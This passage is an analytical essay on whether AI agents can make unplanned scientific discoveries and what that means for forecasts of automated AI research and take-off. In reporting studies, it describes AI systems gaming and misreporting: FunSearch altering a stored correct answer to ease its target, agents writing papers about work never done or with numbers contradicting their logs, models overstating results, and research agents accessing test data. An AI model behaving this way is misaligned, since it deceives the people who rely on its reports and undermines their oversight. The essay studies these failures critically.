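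The program had rediscovered a technique from a famous early-1990s experiment by Leonard Mandel, which Krenn hadn't known about. Nobody had applied it to complex entanglement before. Krenn and his colleagues published a paper on the idea in 2017. He says none of them invented it and that they "just analysed what the computer has shown to us".

In their follow-up, they counted the ways of combining one, two, three and four photon sources and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. They looked these numbers up in an online encyclopedia of number sequences and were surprised again to find the same series in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Physicists can now translate questions about such experiments into questions about networks and back. According to Krenn, people have used this to make several new discoveries, and a number of groups have confirmed some of the predictions in the laboratory.

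Krenn noticed the ten-dimensional design because he had expected no more than nine dimensions. His program reported it like any other success. If he had set the program to reject anything above nine as a bug, which would have seemed sensible, he would have lost the discovery. He could easily rule out an artefact because the simulation let him trace every photon through the design.

A later example is Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which worked on the cap set problem. The problem asks for the largest set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. A language model wrote short programs that ranked the points, and another program built a set from each ranking and measured its size. FunSearch also improved the rules for packing bins.

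When the researchers read the code of a high-scoring program, they noticed that it used each coordinate's position only through its remainder after division by four. The program therefore gave the same rank to points whose coordinates differed only by a certain rotation. The researchers checked the set the program had built, found the same symmetry, and guessed that larger symmetric sets existed. When they restricted the search to symmetric sets, they quickly found much larger ones and made the largest improvement in twenty years to the known lower bound on the size of cap sets.

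The discovery was Mertonian, meaning that an unexpected clue helped the researchers with a problem they were already working on, in this case finding large sets. They could see the clue only because the system's output was readable code. A bare list of points would have scored just as well, but they would have learned much less from it.

FunSearch also found ways to cheat. In one case it located the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed that answer to make the target easier to reach. A surprisingly high score from an AI system may therefore be a new kind of artefact, produced by the search itself. Dharna and colleagues conclude that people are still needed to distinguish breakthroughs from exploits.

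The table shows who carried out the early steps in the three cases.

| Case | Exposure | Noticing | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten-dimensional entanglement (2014)** | A program combining laboratory equipment | Krenn | Krenn and Zeilinger |
| **Symmetric cap sets (2023)** | A language model writing code | Researchers who read the code | The same researchers |
| **ART (2026)** | Agents reading DNA | An agent | An agent at first, then biologists, who have not finished |

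The agent that found ART did a job that people had done in the other two cases. One disputed example doesn't establish a trend, but it is the kind of result that better models should produce. Krenn's program could only calculate the properties of an experiment, whereas a language model can compare a result with much of the published literature.

### A good idea among hundreds

Another story in the collection is about whether researchers take up ideas generated by AI. In 2024 researchers at Sakana AI and two universities released The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas in machine learning, tests them and writes papers. It generated hundreds of papers in a week. One proposed studying grokking, the delayed learning that OpenAI found in a forgotten training run, by tracking how far the network could be compressed. Months later DeMoss and colleagues published *The Complexity Dynamics of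 Grokking*, which explored effectively the same idea in more depth and with better execution.

Jeff Clune, who worked on The AI Scientist, pointed out the similarity between the system's proposal and the human team's idea. Dharna and colleagues say the human team reached the idea independently. Nothing had marked the system's proposal as better than the hundreds of others, and a person who noticed the similarity afterwards already knew which idea to look for.

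This suggests that AI systems make few discoveries partly because they struggle to pick out good ideas. Generating a thousand ideas takes little effort, but finding the good one requires either research taste or an experiment to test each idea.

### Trials on open-ended research

Anecdotes about successes leave out the failures. Several research groups have therefore tested agents on research questions where no simple score measures success, and the agents did badly.

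In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. They asked it to write a paper good enough for a leading conference and gave it six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power and web access. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

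The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, but they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them when the results were negative. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. They treated a weak test as conclusive, as did the laboratory that discarded Barry Marshall's plates after 48 hours.

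The two agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later identified, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The trial covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI system's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same faults. Stronger models have come out since, and the team plans to test some of them.

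Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a narrower test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they were not inventing the method because they already had information about it.

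Epoch gave the agents a defined task with a score, which should have suited them. The task seems to have been hard because improving the score required a new idea, not just better settings. One method is a small sample, though, and the people who invented it were not limited to Epoch's budget. Other teams try to find good training methods and fail, and a fair comparison would include them.

### Explaining an anomaly

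*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what happens after someone has noticed an anomaly. The team worked with scientists to build 26 tasks in fields from neuroscience to astrophysics. Each begins with observations that challenge the experts' understanding. In a plasma physics task, for example, different models predict different power outputs for the same fusion reactor under the same conditions. The agent runs simulated experiments and submits a mechanism that explains the puzzle, as text and as a working program.

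Geng and colleagues scored each mechanism on whether it respected basic scientific constraints, how well it predicted new data, and whether it supported insights that experts considered important (306 in all). They told the agents that insight would count as well as prediction.

| | Predictive accuracy | Insights supported | Tasks where the mechanism broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
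| **Claude Opus 5** | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| **Human scientists** | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The best agents predicted almost as well as the human mechanisms but explained much less. A program can fit the data without containing anything a scientist could apply to another problem. Geng and colleagues say the agents treated the tasks as optimisation, did not run experiments to reduce their uncertainty, and explored too few alternatives.

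The gap in insight is probably smaller than it looks. The experts drew many of the 306 insights from published human work, which favours the human mechanisms. People also had years to work on these problems, whereas each agent had four hours. But the agents did not use all the steps available to them, as none of the seven models tested averaged much more than 200 of the 1,000 allowed per task.

The low scores on *EurekaBench* point to problems with interpretation and follow-up. They can't be due to a failure to notice the anomaly, because the benchmark provides it at the start. These problems are more serious for automated discovery than a failure to notice would be, because an operator can more easily tell an agent what to look at than how to understand it.

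### Agents that report work they did not do

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) report the most worrying result in *Into the Unknown*. They asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to suggest unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and to state what a successful one would have to show. About half of the 15 resulting problems, such as finding out where a method for simulating plasmas breaks down, had no single number to improve. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15, with no time limit.

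None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check in which a single fault meant failure. Most often, the failing papers described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents never passed.

GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead over the others may partly reflect a bias toward its own work. That bias can't explain why it failed every one of its own papers on at least one of the conditions. A more important limitation is that papers were graded on whether they met all of a scientist's requirements, which many published papers might not meet either. Lee and colleagues did not grade human-written papers the same way.

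False reporting is especially harmful to serendipity. An unexpected result usually first appears as a discrepancy between what a researcher planned to write and what the records show. If an agent leaves that discrepancy out of its paper, readers lose the evidence they would need to notice the result. The earlier studies of how agents handle evidence found that agents often overlook a surprising result, but here they sometimes replaced it with the expected one. The operator can, however, compare a paper with its logs, which is seldom possible with a human laboratory.

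Lee and colleagues also saw the agents reduce the scope of their projects without being asked and fail to backtrack when an approach wasn't working. Kirgis and colleagues had found the same reluctance to backtrack, and Dunbar had found it among his students.

### Keeping a scientist in charge of direction

One response is to let people choose the direction and leave the rest to agents. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a system that investigates one hypothesis at a time and then stops. A scientist reads its findings and selects, edits or replaces the next hypothesis.

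The system did well without a scientist when the goal was a single score. It classified variable stars with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for a model based on expert-designed features. A version steered by an expert predicted the effects of protein mutations better than an unsupervised run did, and better than all but one of 106 published methods. The advantage of steering was measured in only a few runs, so it may be partly due to luck.

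In a project led by a computational biologist, the system identified a group of "relay genes" in immune cells. These genes influence many others, are influenced by many, and turn up unusually often in studies of autoimmune disease. It is hard to say who made the discovery, because the agents did the analysis but an expert repeatedly decided which results to pursue further, and much of research taste consists of making such decisions.

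Queen and colleagues also built agents that audit a project's records. One found that the research agents had gained access to the test data while developing a model. The team went back to an earlier version, blocked that access and ran the research again. Tools like this could help separate surprising findings from artefacts, although a scientist would still have to decide which findings to care about.

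### Patel's question

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why language models that had memorised so much human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel suggested that a moderately intelligent person who knew as much would notice when facts from two parts of medicine together point to a cure. Don Swanson had done something like this when he linked fish oil to Raynaud's disease, though he had read far less text than any language model is trained on.

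When Patel raised the question with the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander in 2025, Alexander replied that people don't do this either. Someone can know two facts for years without seeing how they are related, and the connection seems obvious only after somebody points it out. The number of possible connections supports his point, since a million facts form about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them useless. No human knows as much as a language model, so nobody can be sure that a person with that much knowledge would do any better.

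Gwern proposed a different explanation in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025). People's minds wander, and ideas sometimes come to them while they are doing something else. A model does nothing between questions, so it has no chance to find connections that nobody asked about. Gwern suggested a background process that would pick pairs of ideas at random, prompt the model for an interesting link between them, have a critic discard the poor links, and save the rest. Most of the computing would be wasted, which may be why companies had not built such a process.

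A simpler reply is that the models of 2023 could not reason well enough to work out what followed from the many facts they knew. Developers had trained them mainly to answer the questions they were given.

AI systems have made many discoveries since Patel asked his question, so its original form is out of date. It is still unexplained why they so rarely make discoveries unprompted. The ART search gives some support to Gwern's proposal. It resembled the proposal in that hundreds of agents examined a huge number of possibilities and discarded almost all of them, though they were reading new data instead of combining memories. After Anthropic paid for a search of that size, an agent noticed something that was not on any list.

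However, lack of opportunity can't be the whole explanation. The agents in *EurekaBench* were given a puzzle and knew that insight would count, but they still explained much less than people had. Better reasoning has clearly helped models with problems they are given, and Claude Fable 5.1 supported more of the insights than Claude Opus 5 or 4.8, so further progress is likely. But models have improved far more at proving theorems than at deciding what is interesting.

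Some connections may also have gone unrecognised. Millions of people discuss their work with language models, and a valuable suggestion in a private conversation leaves no public trace unless the user sees its worth and tests it. The grokking proposal was public, but nobody seems to have taken it up.

### More papers on fewer topics

AI could also affect serendipity by changing what human scientists work on. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI methods. Scientists who used these methods published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders more than a year earlier.

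Collectively, though, their research covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics. The team measured this by representing each paper as a point in an abstract space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and comparing how widely the points were spread. AI use was also associated with 22% less engagement between scientists, which suggests that people were concentrating on the same popular work without building much on each other's.

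Hao and colleagues think this happens because AI tools work best where there is already plenty of data. Scientists therefore move towards well-studied questions and away from areas where somebody would first have to collect the data. This benefits each scientist, but science as a whole may lose some of the unusual combinations of interests that helped Fleming.

The study can't prove that AI caused the narrowing, because the scientists who adopted it may already have preferred crowded fields. The narrowing was also modest, at less than 5%. Most of the papers used older forms of machine learning and came out before AI research agents existed, so agents could have a quite different effect.

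Agents may narrow research further. Queen and colleagues cite research showing that language models asked repeatedly for ideas tend to produce very similar ones, which supports Khosrowi's concern that shared systems could make research more uniform. But an operator can have an agent study an unfashionable topic for a few dollars. Anthropic's 950 agents examined far more enzymes than any biologist would have had the patience to, but only within the one family that its scientists had picked.

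## What the evidence means for forecasts of automated research

Forecasters who model a take-off usually assume that research effort turns into progress at some rate. None of the leading models has a separate term for discoveries that nobody planned. If AI agents are much better at solving the problems people give them than at making such discoveries, progress may be slower than forecast. How much slower depends mainly on whether planned work can replace the missing discoveries.

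### Where new ideas enter the models

The research organisation Forethought has made one of the most detailed cases for a take-off. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, ask what would happen once AI systems could do all the research on AI software. Better software would then speed up the research that improves it, and progress would keep accelerating if a doubling of total research effort more than doubled the software's efficiency. Eth and Davidson conclude from past rates of improvement in algorithms that this could happen even without more computer chips. They also think developers could find ways around two bottlenecks, the months it takes to train a new system and the large amount of computing power often needed to test ideas.

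A companion paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, assumes that software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching its limits, which equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. In one illustration, a millionfold gain turns 30,000 AI researchers who each think 30 times as fast as a person into 30 million who think 120 times as fast and are far more capable. Forethought calls the model "extremely basic" and puts little faith in the specific numbers.

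Estimates of the rate of return on research already include unplanned discoveries, because they are calculated from past human progress, some of which came from accidents. Nobody has separated those accidents out. Anyone who applies the same rate to AI researchers is assuming that they will have useful accidents as often, for the same effort, as people did.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, gives research taste a central role. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass the best people at almost all mental work. Its core is two equations:

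research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ *S*^β

Here *S* is software efficiency, and β measures how quickly research gets harder as *S* rises. Taste doubles *m* times for each doubling of effective compute (training compute multiplied by *S*). If computing power and experiment throughput stay fixed, taste is proportional to *S*^m, so the growth rate of *S* is proportional to *S*^(m − β). Better taste alone can therefore make progress accelerate if *m* is greater than β. For example, if β = 0.5, each doubling of *S* raises the growth rate by about 7% when *m* = 0.6 and lowers it by about 7% when *m* = 0.4. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose parameters that give a 38% chance of acceleration from taste alone.

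Unplanned discovery could affect every part of this model. More experiments expose researchers to more surprises, taste helps them decide which surprises to pursue, and a discovery that opens a new field might make research easier for a while. But the model treats taste as a single quantity, when an agent could be excellent at choosing the next experiment towards its goal and still ignore a strange result unrelated to it.

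In economists' "weak link" models, the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Benjamin Jones (2025) shows in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Unplanned discovery would fit easily into this framework as a group of tasks at which AI is less productive.

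Charles Jones of Stanford comes closest to naming the problem in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), where he points out that computers can invert matrices very fast, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and "what hypothesis to test". In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Christopher Tonetti model the economy as separate tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so the tasks that still need people become weak links. In slides on the same work, they estimate that businesses have historically automated about 2% of the remaining tasks each year, a rate at which automating half of them would take about 34 years. They call this measurement "heroic" because it relies on ChatGPT's research tool.

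The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) argues that even the fastest of Charles Jones's scenarios is too slow. In that scenario, annual economic growth reaches 13% by 2040, but the blogger expects at least 30% because they think automation will happen sooner. The equivalent disagreement about research is over how long recognising important surprises will continue at human speed.

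### A calculation with two speeds

Suppose a share *s* of progress needs unplanned discoveries. Automation speeds those up by a factor *a* and everything else by a factor *A*. If research needs both kinds of work, the overall speed-up is:

1 ÷ ((1 − *s*)/*A* + *s*/*a*)

Consider a hypothetical research programme that takes people 100 months, 20 of which they spend on unplanned discoveries (*s* = 0.2). If AI does the planned work 25 times as fast (*A* = 25), those 80 months shrink to 3.2. If it does not speed up the unplanned discoveries (*a* = 1), they still take 20 months, and the whole programme takes 23.2 months, which is only about 4.3 times as fast as before. With *a* = 5, the 20 months shrink to 4, and the overall speed-up is 13.9.

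The overall speed-up is very different if planned work can replace unplanned discoveries. It is then (1 − *s*)*A* + *sa*. In the time that 100 units of progress used to take, planned work contributes 2,000 units instead of 80, and unplanned discoveries still contribute 20. The speed-up is 20.2, so failing to improve at serendipity has very little effect on the total.

Reality may lie between these extremes. Economists often represent partial substitution by multiplying the inputs, which here gives an overall speed-up of *A*^(1 − *s*) × *a*^*s*. The table shows how it varies with *s* when *A* = 25.

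| Share needing unplanned discovery (*s*) | Both needed, *a* = 1 | Both needed, *a* = 5 | Partly replaceable, *a* = 1 | Fully replaceable, *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 11.4 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 23.8 |
| **One in six** | 5.0 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 21.0 |
| **20%** | 4.3 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| **30%** | 3.0 | 11.4 | 9.5 | 17.8 |

The rows cover the plausible range of *s*, based on the counts of grants, papers and drugs. Those counts are only a rough guide, because they measure shares of discoveries, mostly in medicine, while *s* in the first formula is a share of research time. But the exact value of *s* matters less than whether planned work can replace accidents. With *s* at one in six, the speed-up rises from 5 if planned work cannot replace accidents to 21 if it can replace them completely. With complete replacement, the speed-up is still nearly 18 when *s* is 30%.

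If both kinds of work are needed, making AI faster at planned work soon adds little. If unplanned work is one-sixth of the total (*s* = 1/6) and AI doesn't speed it up (*a* = 1), the overall speed-up can never exceed six. Raising *A*, the speed-up of planned work, from 25 to 250 increases the overall speed-up only from 5 to 5.9. Keeping *A* at 25 and raising *a* from 1 to 2 increases it to 8.6. An AI company with *A* at 25 and *a* at 1 would have a strong reason to work on *a*, since unplanned work would take up five-sixths of its research time. *a* would therefore be unlikely to stay at 1 for long if money and effort could raise it.

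The formula could also be too optimistic. If unplanned discoveries arrived at a fixed rate per year, and every further advance had to wait for one, research would go no faster than before, however quickly agents did the rest of the work.

One way to estimate *a* is to compare automated and human laboratories at each step of a serendipitous discovery. Suppose an automated laboratory runs 25 times as many experiments as a human one, and its agents are half as likely as human researchers to notice a promising anomaly and 40% as likely to pursue a noticed one successfully. Then *a* = 25 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 5. If the operators allow so little follow-up that the 40% drops to 8%, *a* falls to 1. The numbers are invented, but they show that a large increase in experiments can compensate for mediocre observers, and that a tight budget for follow-up can cancel the gain.

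### How much faster AI research has become

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

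Doubling the pace of AI progress requires a much bigger increase in the work that researchers get done, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Improving algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must rise four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the necessary increase at perhaps tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

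Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of that acceleration is due to AI. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would also have had good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. After accounting for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. His formula makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so a tenfold rise in labour alone makes progress about 3.5 times as fast.

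Serendipity depends on surprises, which come from experiments and not from labour alone. If agents supply ten times as much labour but computing power limits them to twice as many experiments, they will meet only about twice as many surprises. But they will also have five times as much labour for each experiment, and could spend some of it reading logs that nobody used to open.

METR's result makes the most pessimistic calculation hard to believe for AI research, at least over a single year. But it provides little evidence about *a*, because the benchmarks it relies on are mostly tasks with clear answers. A company could double its progress on those benchmarks without making any more unplanned discoveries.

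### Whether steady improvements are enough

The recent history of AI is the best argument that take-off doesn't need serendipity. Companies got most of their gains from planned work, such as using more computing power and adopting the transformer, a network designed for translation. Several groups independently found step-by-step reasoning, the one accident of comparable importance. Planned search therefore seems a fairly good substitute for accidents in AI research, which favours the right-hand columns of the table.

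There is also no sign yet that steady improvement is about to stop. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. According to Lorica, METR was referring to the next year. But a year of faster progress is much less than the 6 to 16 years' worth in Forethought's model. Planned work could drive the first part of a take-off and still slow down later, when researchers have used up the ideas they already know how to look for.

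Another argument is that more research will also produce more accidents. Discoveries that follow from a new instrument probably depend on how many people are using it, and if one agent misses something, a later one may find it. In software, the delay before someone repeats a missed accident might shrink from years to days. The argument is weaker if agents run many near-identical experiments, as did the scientists who never saw that daylight affects bacteria because they always kept the lighting the same.

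EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* provides a rough test of whether more research reliably produces proportionally more valuable accidental discoveries. If it did, productivity should probably have grown faster in recent decades, when economies added a great many researchers. Instead, productivity growth has been weak by historical standards. But economic growth depends on much besides research, and the easiest discoveries may already have been made before the new researchers arrived. The evidence therefore counts against a proportional relationship but does not show how many accidental discoveries the extra research produced.

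### New paradigms and slow experiments

Incremental work can lead to a new paradigm in AI, as it did when the transformer was designed for an existing problem, translation. Some people think that AI will eventually need another paradigm and that incremental work can't find it. But the only unplanned part of the transformer's success was how its advantage grew with scale, and a company that tests many new designs at several scales could discover another such advantage deliberately. It would miss a design that looked bad at every scale it could test, or one whose main benefit was on a task left out of the tests.

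The transformer is only one example, which is too few to tell how often paradigms come from accidents. If the next paradigm does require a lucky accident, a forecast would need to include a delay of unknown length in the middle of a take-off, rather than a uniform slowdown. For example, researchers could go 25 times as fast for a year and then wait several years for an idea, which an average such as *s* = one in six would not show.

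Physical experiments raise a firmer objection, because some of them take a fixed time. Ronald Hare's plates needed four or five cool days before they looked like Alexander Fleming's. A laboratory can increase exposure by running a thousand plates at once, but it can't choose the next experiment until it sees the results. Five follow-ups in a row, each taking five days, will take 25 days no matter how many plates run in parallel, even if the software does all its reasoning in a second.

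This objection matters little for a take-off limited to software, where a follow-up may take minutes. It matters more for forecasts that AI will go on to transform medicine, materials or energy. Even in software, training runs take time, which Forethought counts as one of the main obstacles to very fast progress.

### Copies with the same blind spots

An AI company can run thousands of copies of one model, but together they may behave more like one researcher than a large research community. Suppose each human researcher has a 40% chance of noticing any given anomaly. If ten researchers notice or miss it independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or more than 99%. If every copy of a model instead notices the same 40% of anomalies and misses the rest, even ten thousand copies will notice only 40% of them.

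Real agents are probably between these cases, because chance affects what a model does on each run. Suppose a model has no chance of noticing half of all anomalies and an 80% chance of noticing each of the others. A single agent would again catch 40% on average. Ten agents together would catch almost exactly 50%, and adding more would hardly help. Testing one agent at a time would give the same 40% average for this model as for agents that make independent mistakes, so a forecast based on such tests could badly overestimate how much a large team would find.

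Nobody seems to have measured whether copies of the same AI model tend to miss the same unexpected research results. Anyone who already had a set of anomalies could easily test this by running the model on each one many times and checking whether the misses cluster. If the misses are scattered, a large team of agents will find most of what a single agent overlooks, but extra copies are of little use if agents miss some anomalies every time and catch the rest every time.

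In a post about coding agents in social science, Anthropic raises the related worry that AI's "distinctive analytical choices" could shape what people collectively understand about society as AI does more of the research. If one model analyses most datasets, the same analytical choices will affect the results of researchers who believe they are working independently.

Human scientists share blind spots too. Training more gastroenterologists would have done less to reveal stomach bacteria than one systematic pathologist did. An AI company can also vary its agents more easily than a university can vary its professors, by giving them different goals, instructions and background reading or by using models from several developers. But models that have learned from much the same text may still overlook the same things. For now, shared blind spots are a good reason not to multiply *a* by the number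 of copies, but they are not evidence that *a* is low.

### Software, mathematics and the laboratory

The answer differs between fields because agents meet different kinds of surprise in them and pay different prices to investigate.

| Field | Where surprises appear | What a follow-up takes | What may hold *a* back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI software** | Training logs and untested behaviour | Often one changed setting and another run, but a great deal of computing for large models | Early stopping, narrow metrics and shared blind spots |
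| **Mathematics** | Worked examples, failed proofs and links between fields | More reasoning, with software to check proofs | Judging what is interesting |
| **Laboratory science** | Organisms, materials, instruments and patients | Days to years, as well as supplies and staff | Missing sensors, waiting and permission |

The best available estimates of *A* by field come from Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), a study co-led by Benjamin Jones. It combines an economic model with an analysis of 207,000 sessions in which researchers used Claude. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), research output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with AI's current abilities and rises up to 15- or 16-fold if AI automates every step that isn't physical. The study presents these figures as scenarios, not forecasts.

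These forecasts don't account for serendipity. If a sixth of progress in computer science depended on unplanned discoveries that still came at human speed, speeding up everything else 16-fold would speed up overall progress only about 4.6-fold. If unplanned discoveries also came five times faster (*a* = 5), the overall speed-up would be about 11.7-fold. The larger speed-up seems more likely for software, because follow-ups take few resources and planned search has so far been a good substitute for unplanned discovery.

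Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry, even without considering accidental discoveries. Across all fields, gathering data takes up 28.6% of research time, according to PyTorchKR, but under 12% of Claude sessions. Researchers hardly used Claude for physical tasks.

Faster thinking could even make it harder to follow up a surprise in a laboratory. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent verifying AI's output, and a shift towards safer questions. An odd result then has to compete for bench time with many planned experiments, each testing a plausible hypothesis. Scientists who choose safer questions may also see fewer odd results.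 These are the scientists' own reports, but they suggest how *A* could rise while *a* falls.

In mathematics, by contrast, ideas are easy to follow up but hard to choose between. The physicist Matthew Schwartz built a toolkit with Claude for exact calculations in quantitative science. Similar calculations turn up in many fields, and Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and about a dozen others. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Claude-shaped science* that these connections were often technically correct but of little scientific interest until he worked with specialists to steer the toolkit towards questions they cared about.

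Still, a low *a* limits mathematics less than it limits biology. Mathematics has a huge stock of posed problems, and people already agree that many of them matter. AI systems can keep solving those for some time before anyone needs them to suggest new ones.

### What past forecasts can show

Recent forecasts of AI progress were mostly too low, which is a reason for caution about lowering a forecast now. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months took six to eighteen months.

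The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although nobody had formally validated the result when he wrote. Todd also reports that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

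One reason Todd gives for his mistake is that he thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having novel insights. People who now expect a large gap between posed and unposed problems could be making the same mistake. The proofs that surprised him, though, answered questions that mathematicians had already asked. They show that solving a posed problem can take a great deal of originality, but they don't show whether a system that can solve one would also notice a better problem along the way.

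Faster scenarios have not been fully accurate either. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and they revised this to about 75% in July 2026. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or total economic output so far. The forecasting record supports larger estimates of *A* for tasks that a program can score. It contains hardly any forecasts about unplanned discoveries, so nobody can say whether people tend to overestimate or underestimate *a*.

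In August 2026, Anthropic asked its staff and a sample of the public what AI would be able to do by 2030. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery. Sampling error can't explain the difference, since the survey included 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, according to PyTorchKR. The staff see unreleased models and know more about the technology, but they also chose to work at an AI company and profit from its success.

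A Nobel-level discovery doesn't have to be serendipitous. Only about one in six major discoveries in the historical record, including Nobel-winning ones, has a reported moment of serendipity. Someone could therefore be confident that AI will earn a Nobel Prize by 2030 and still doubt that it will make a chance discovery like that of penicillin. The survey did not cover whether the discovery would answer a question that people had posed.

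*Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI survey of scientists (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), found that 98% of respondents expected AI to raise the rate of discovery in their field. The reason they gave most often was that AI would help them finish research tasks faster, which is a prediction about *A*. However, the survey also found that scientists exploring new directions often ask AI what to investigate, so some of them already use it for more than carrying out their plans.

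### What should move a forecast

The most informative evidence would come from inside AI companies, where agents now do much of the research. If agents ran 95% of a company's experiments but people still noticed most of the important surprises first, *a* would be low, and progress might slow once the company had used up its planned ideas. If agents noticed a growing share, and some of those findings changed how the company trained its models, forecasters should raise *a*. A company could easily collect these figures by recording whether a person or an agent first reported each unexpected result and what came of it.

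Progress on well-defined tasks might continue at twice its old pace or faster while agents still fail at open-ended research and at inventing training methods as good as those people invent. That would also be a warning, because it would suggest that the headline acceleration overstates progress on the work a long take-off requires. If scores on open-ended research rose just as quickly instead, the gap between *A* and *a* would look temporary.

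Forecasters should also watch how slowdowns in progress end. If a company gets less and less from added labour and computing power until an unexpected finding restores the old pace, then planned work was not a good substitute for serendipity, and the left-hand columns of the table deserve more weight. If a slowdown ends because someone systematically tried enough alternatives, the right-hand columns deserve more weight. One episode of either kind would be weak evidence, but it would bear directly on how well planned work can replace serendipity, which is what forecasters know least about.

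Forecasters would have reason to expect faster progress in laboratory science if backlogs of untested hypotheses shrank and more money went to unplanned follow-ups, even if AI models had not improved. They would have reason to expect slower progress if the backlogs grew. Another proof of a famous conjecture should hardly change their estimate of *a*, because AI systems have already answered questions of that kind.
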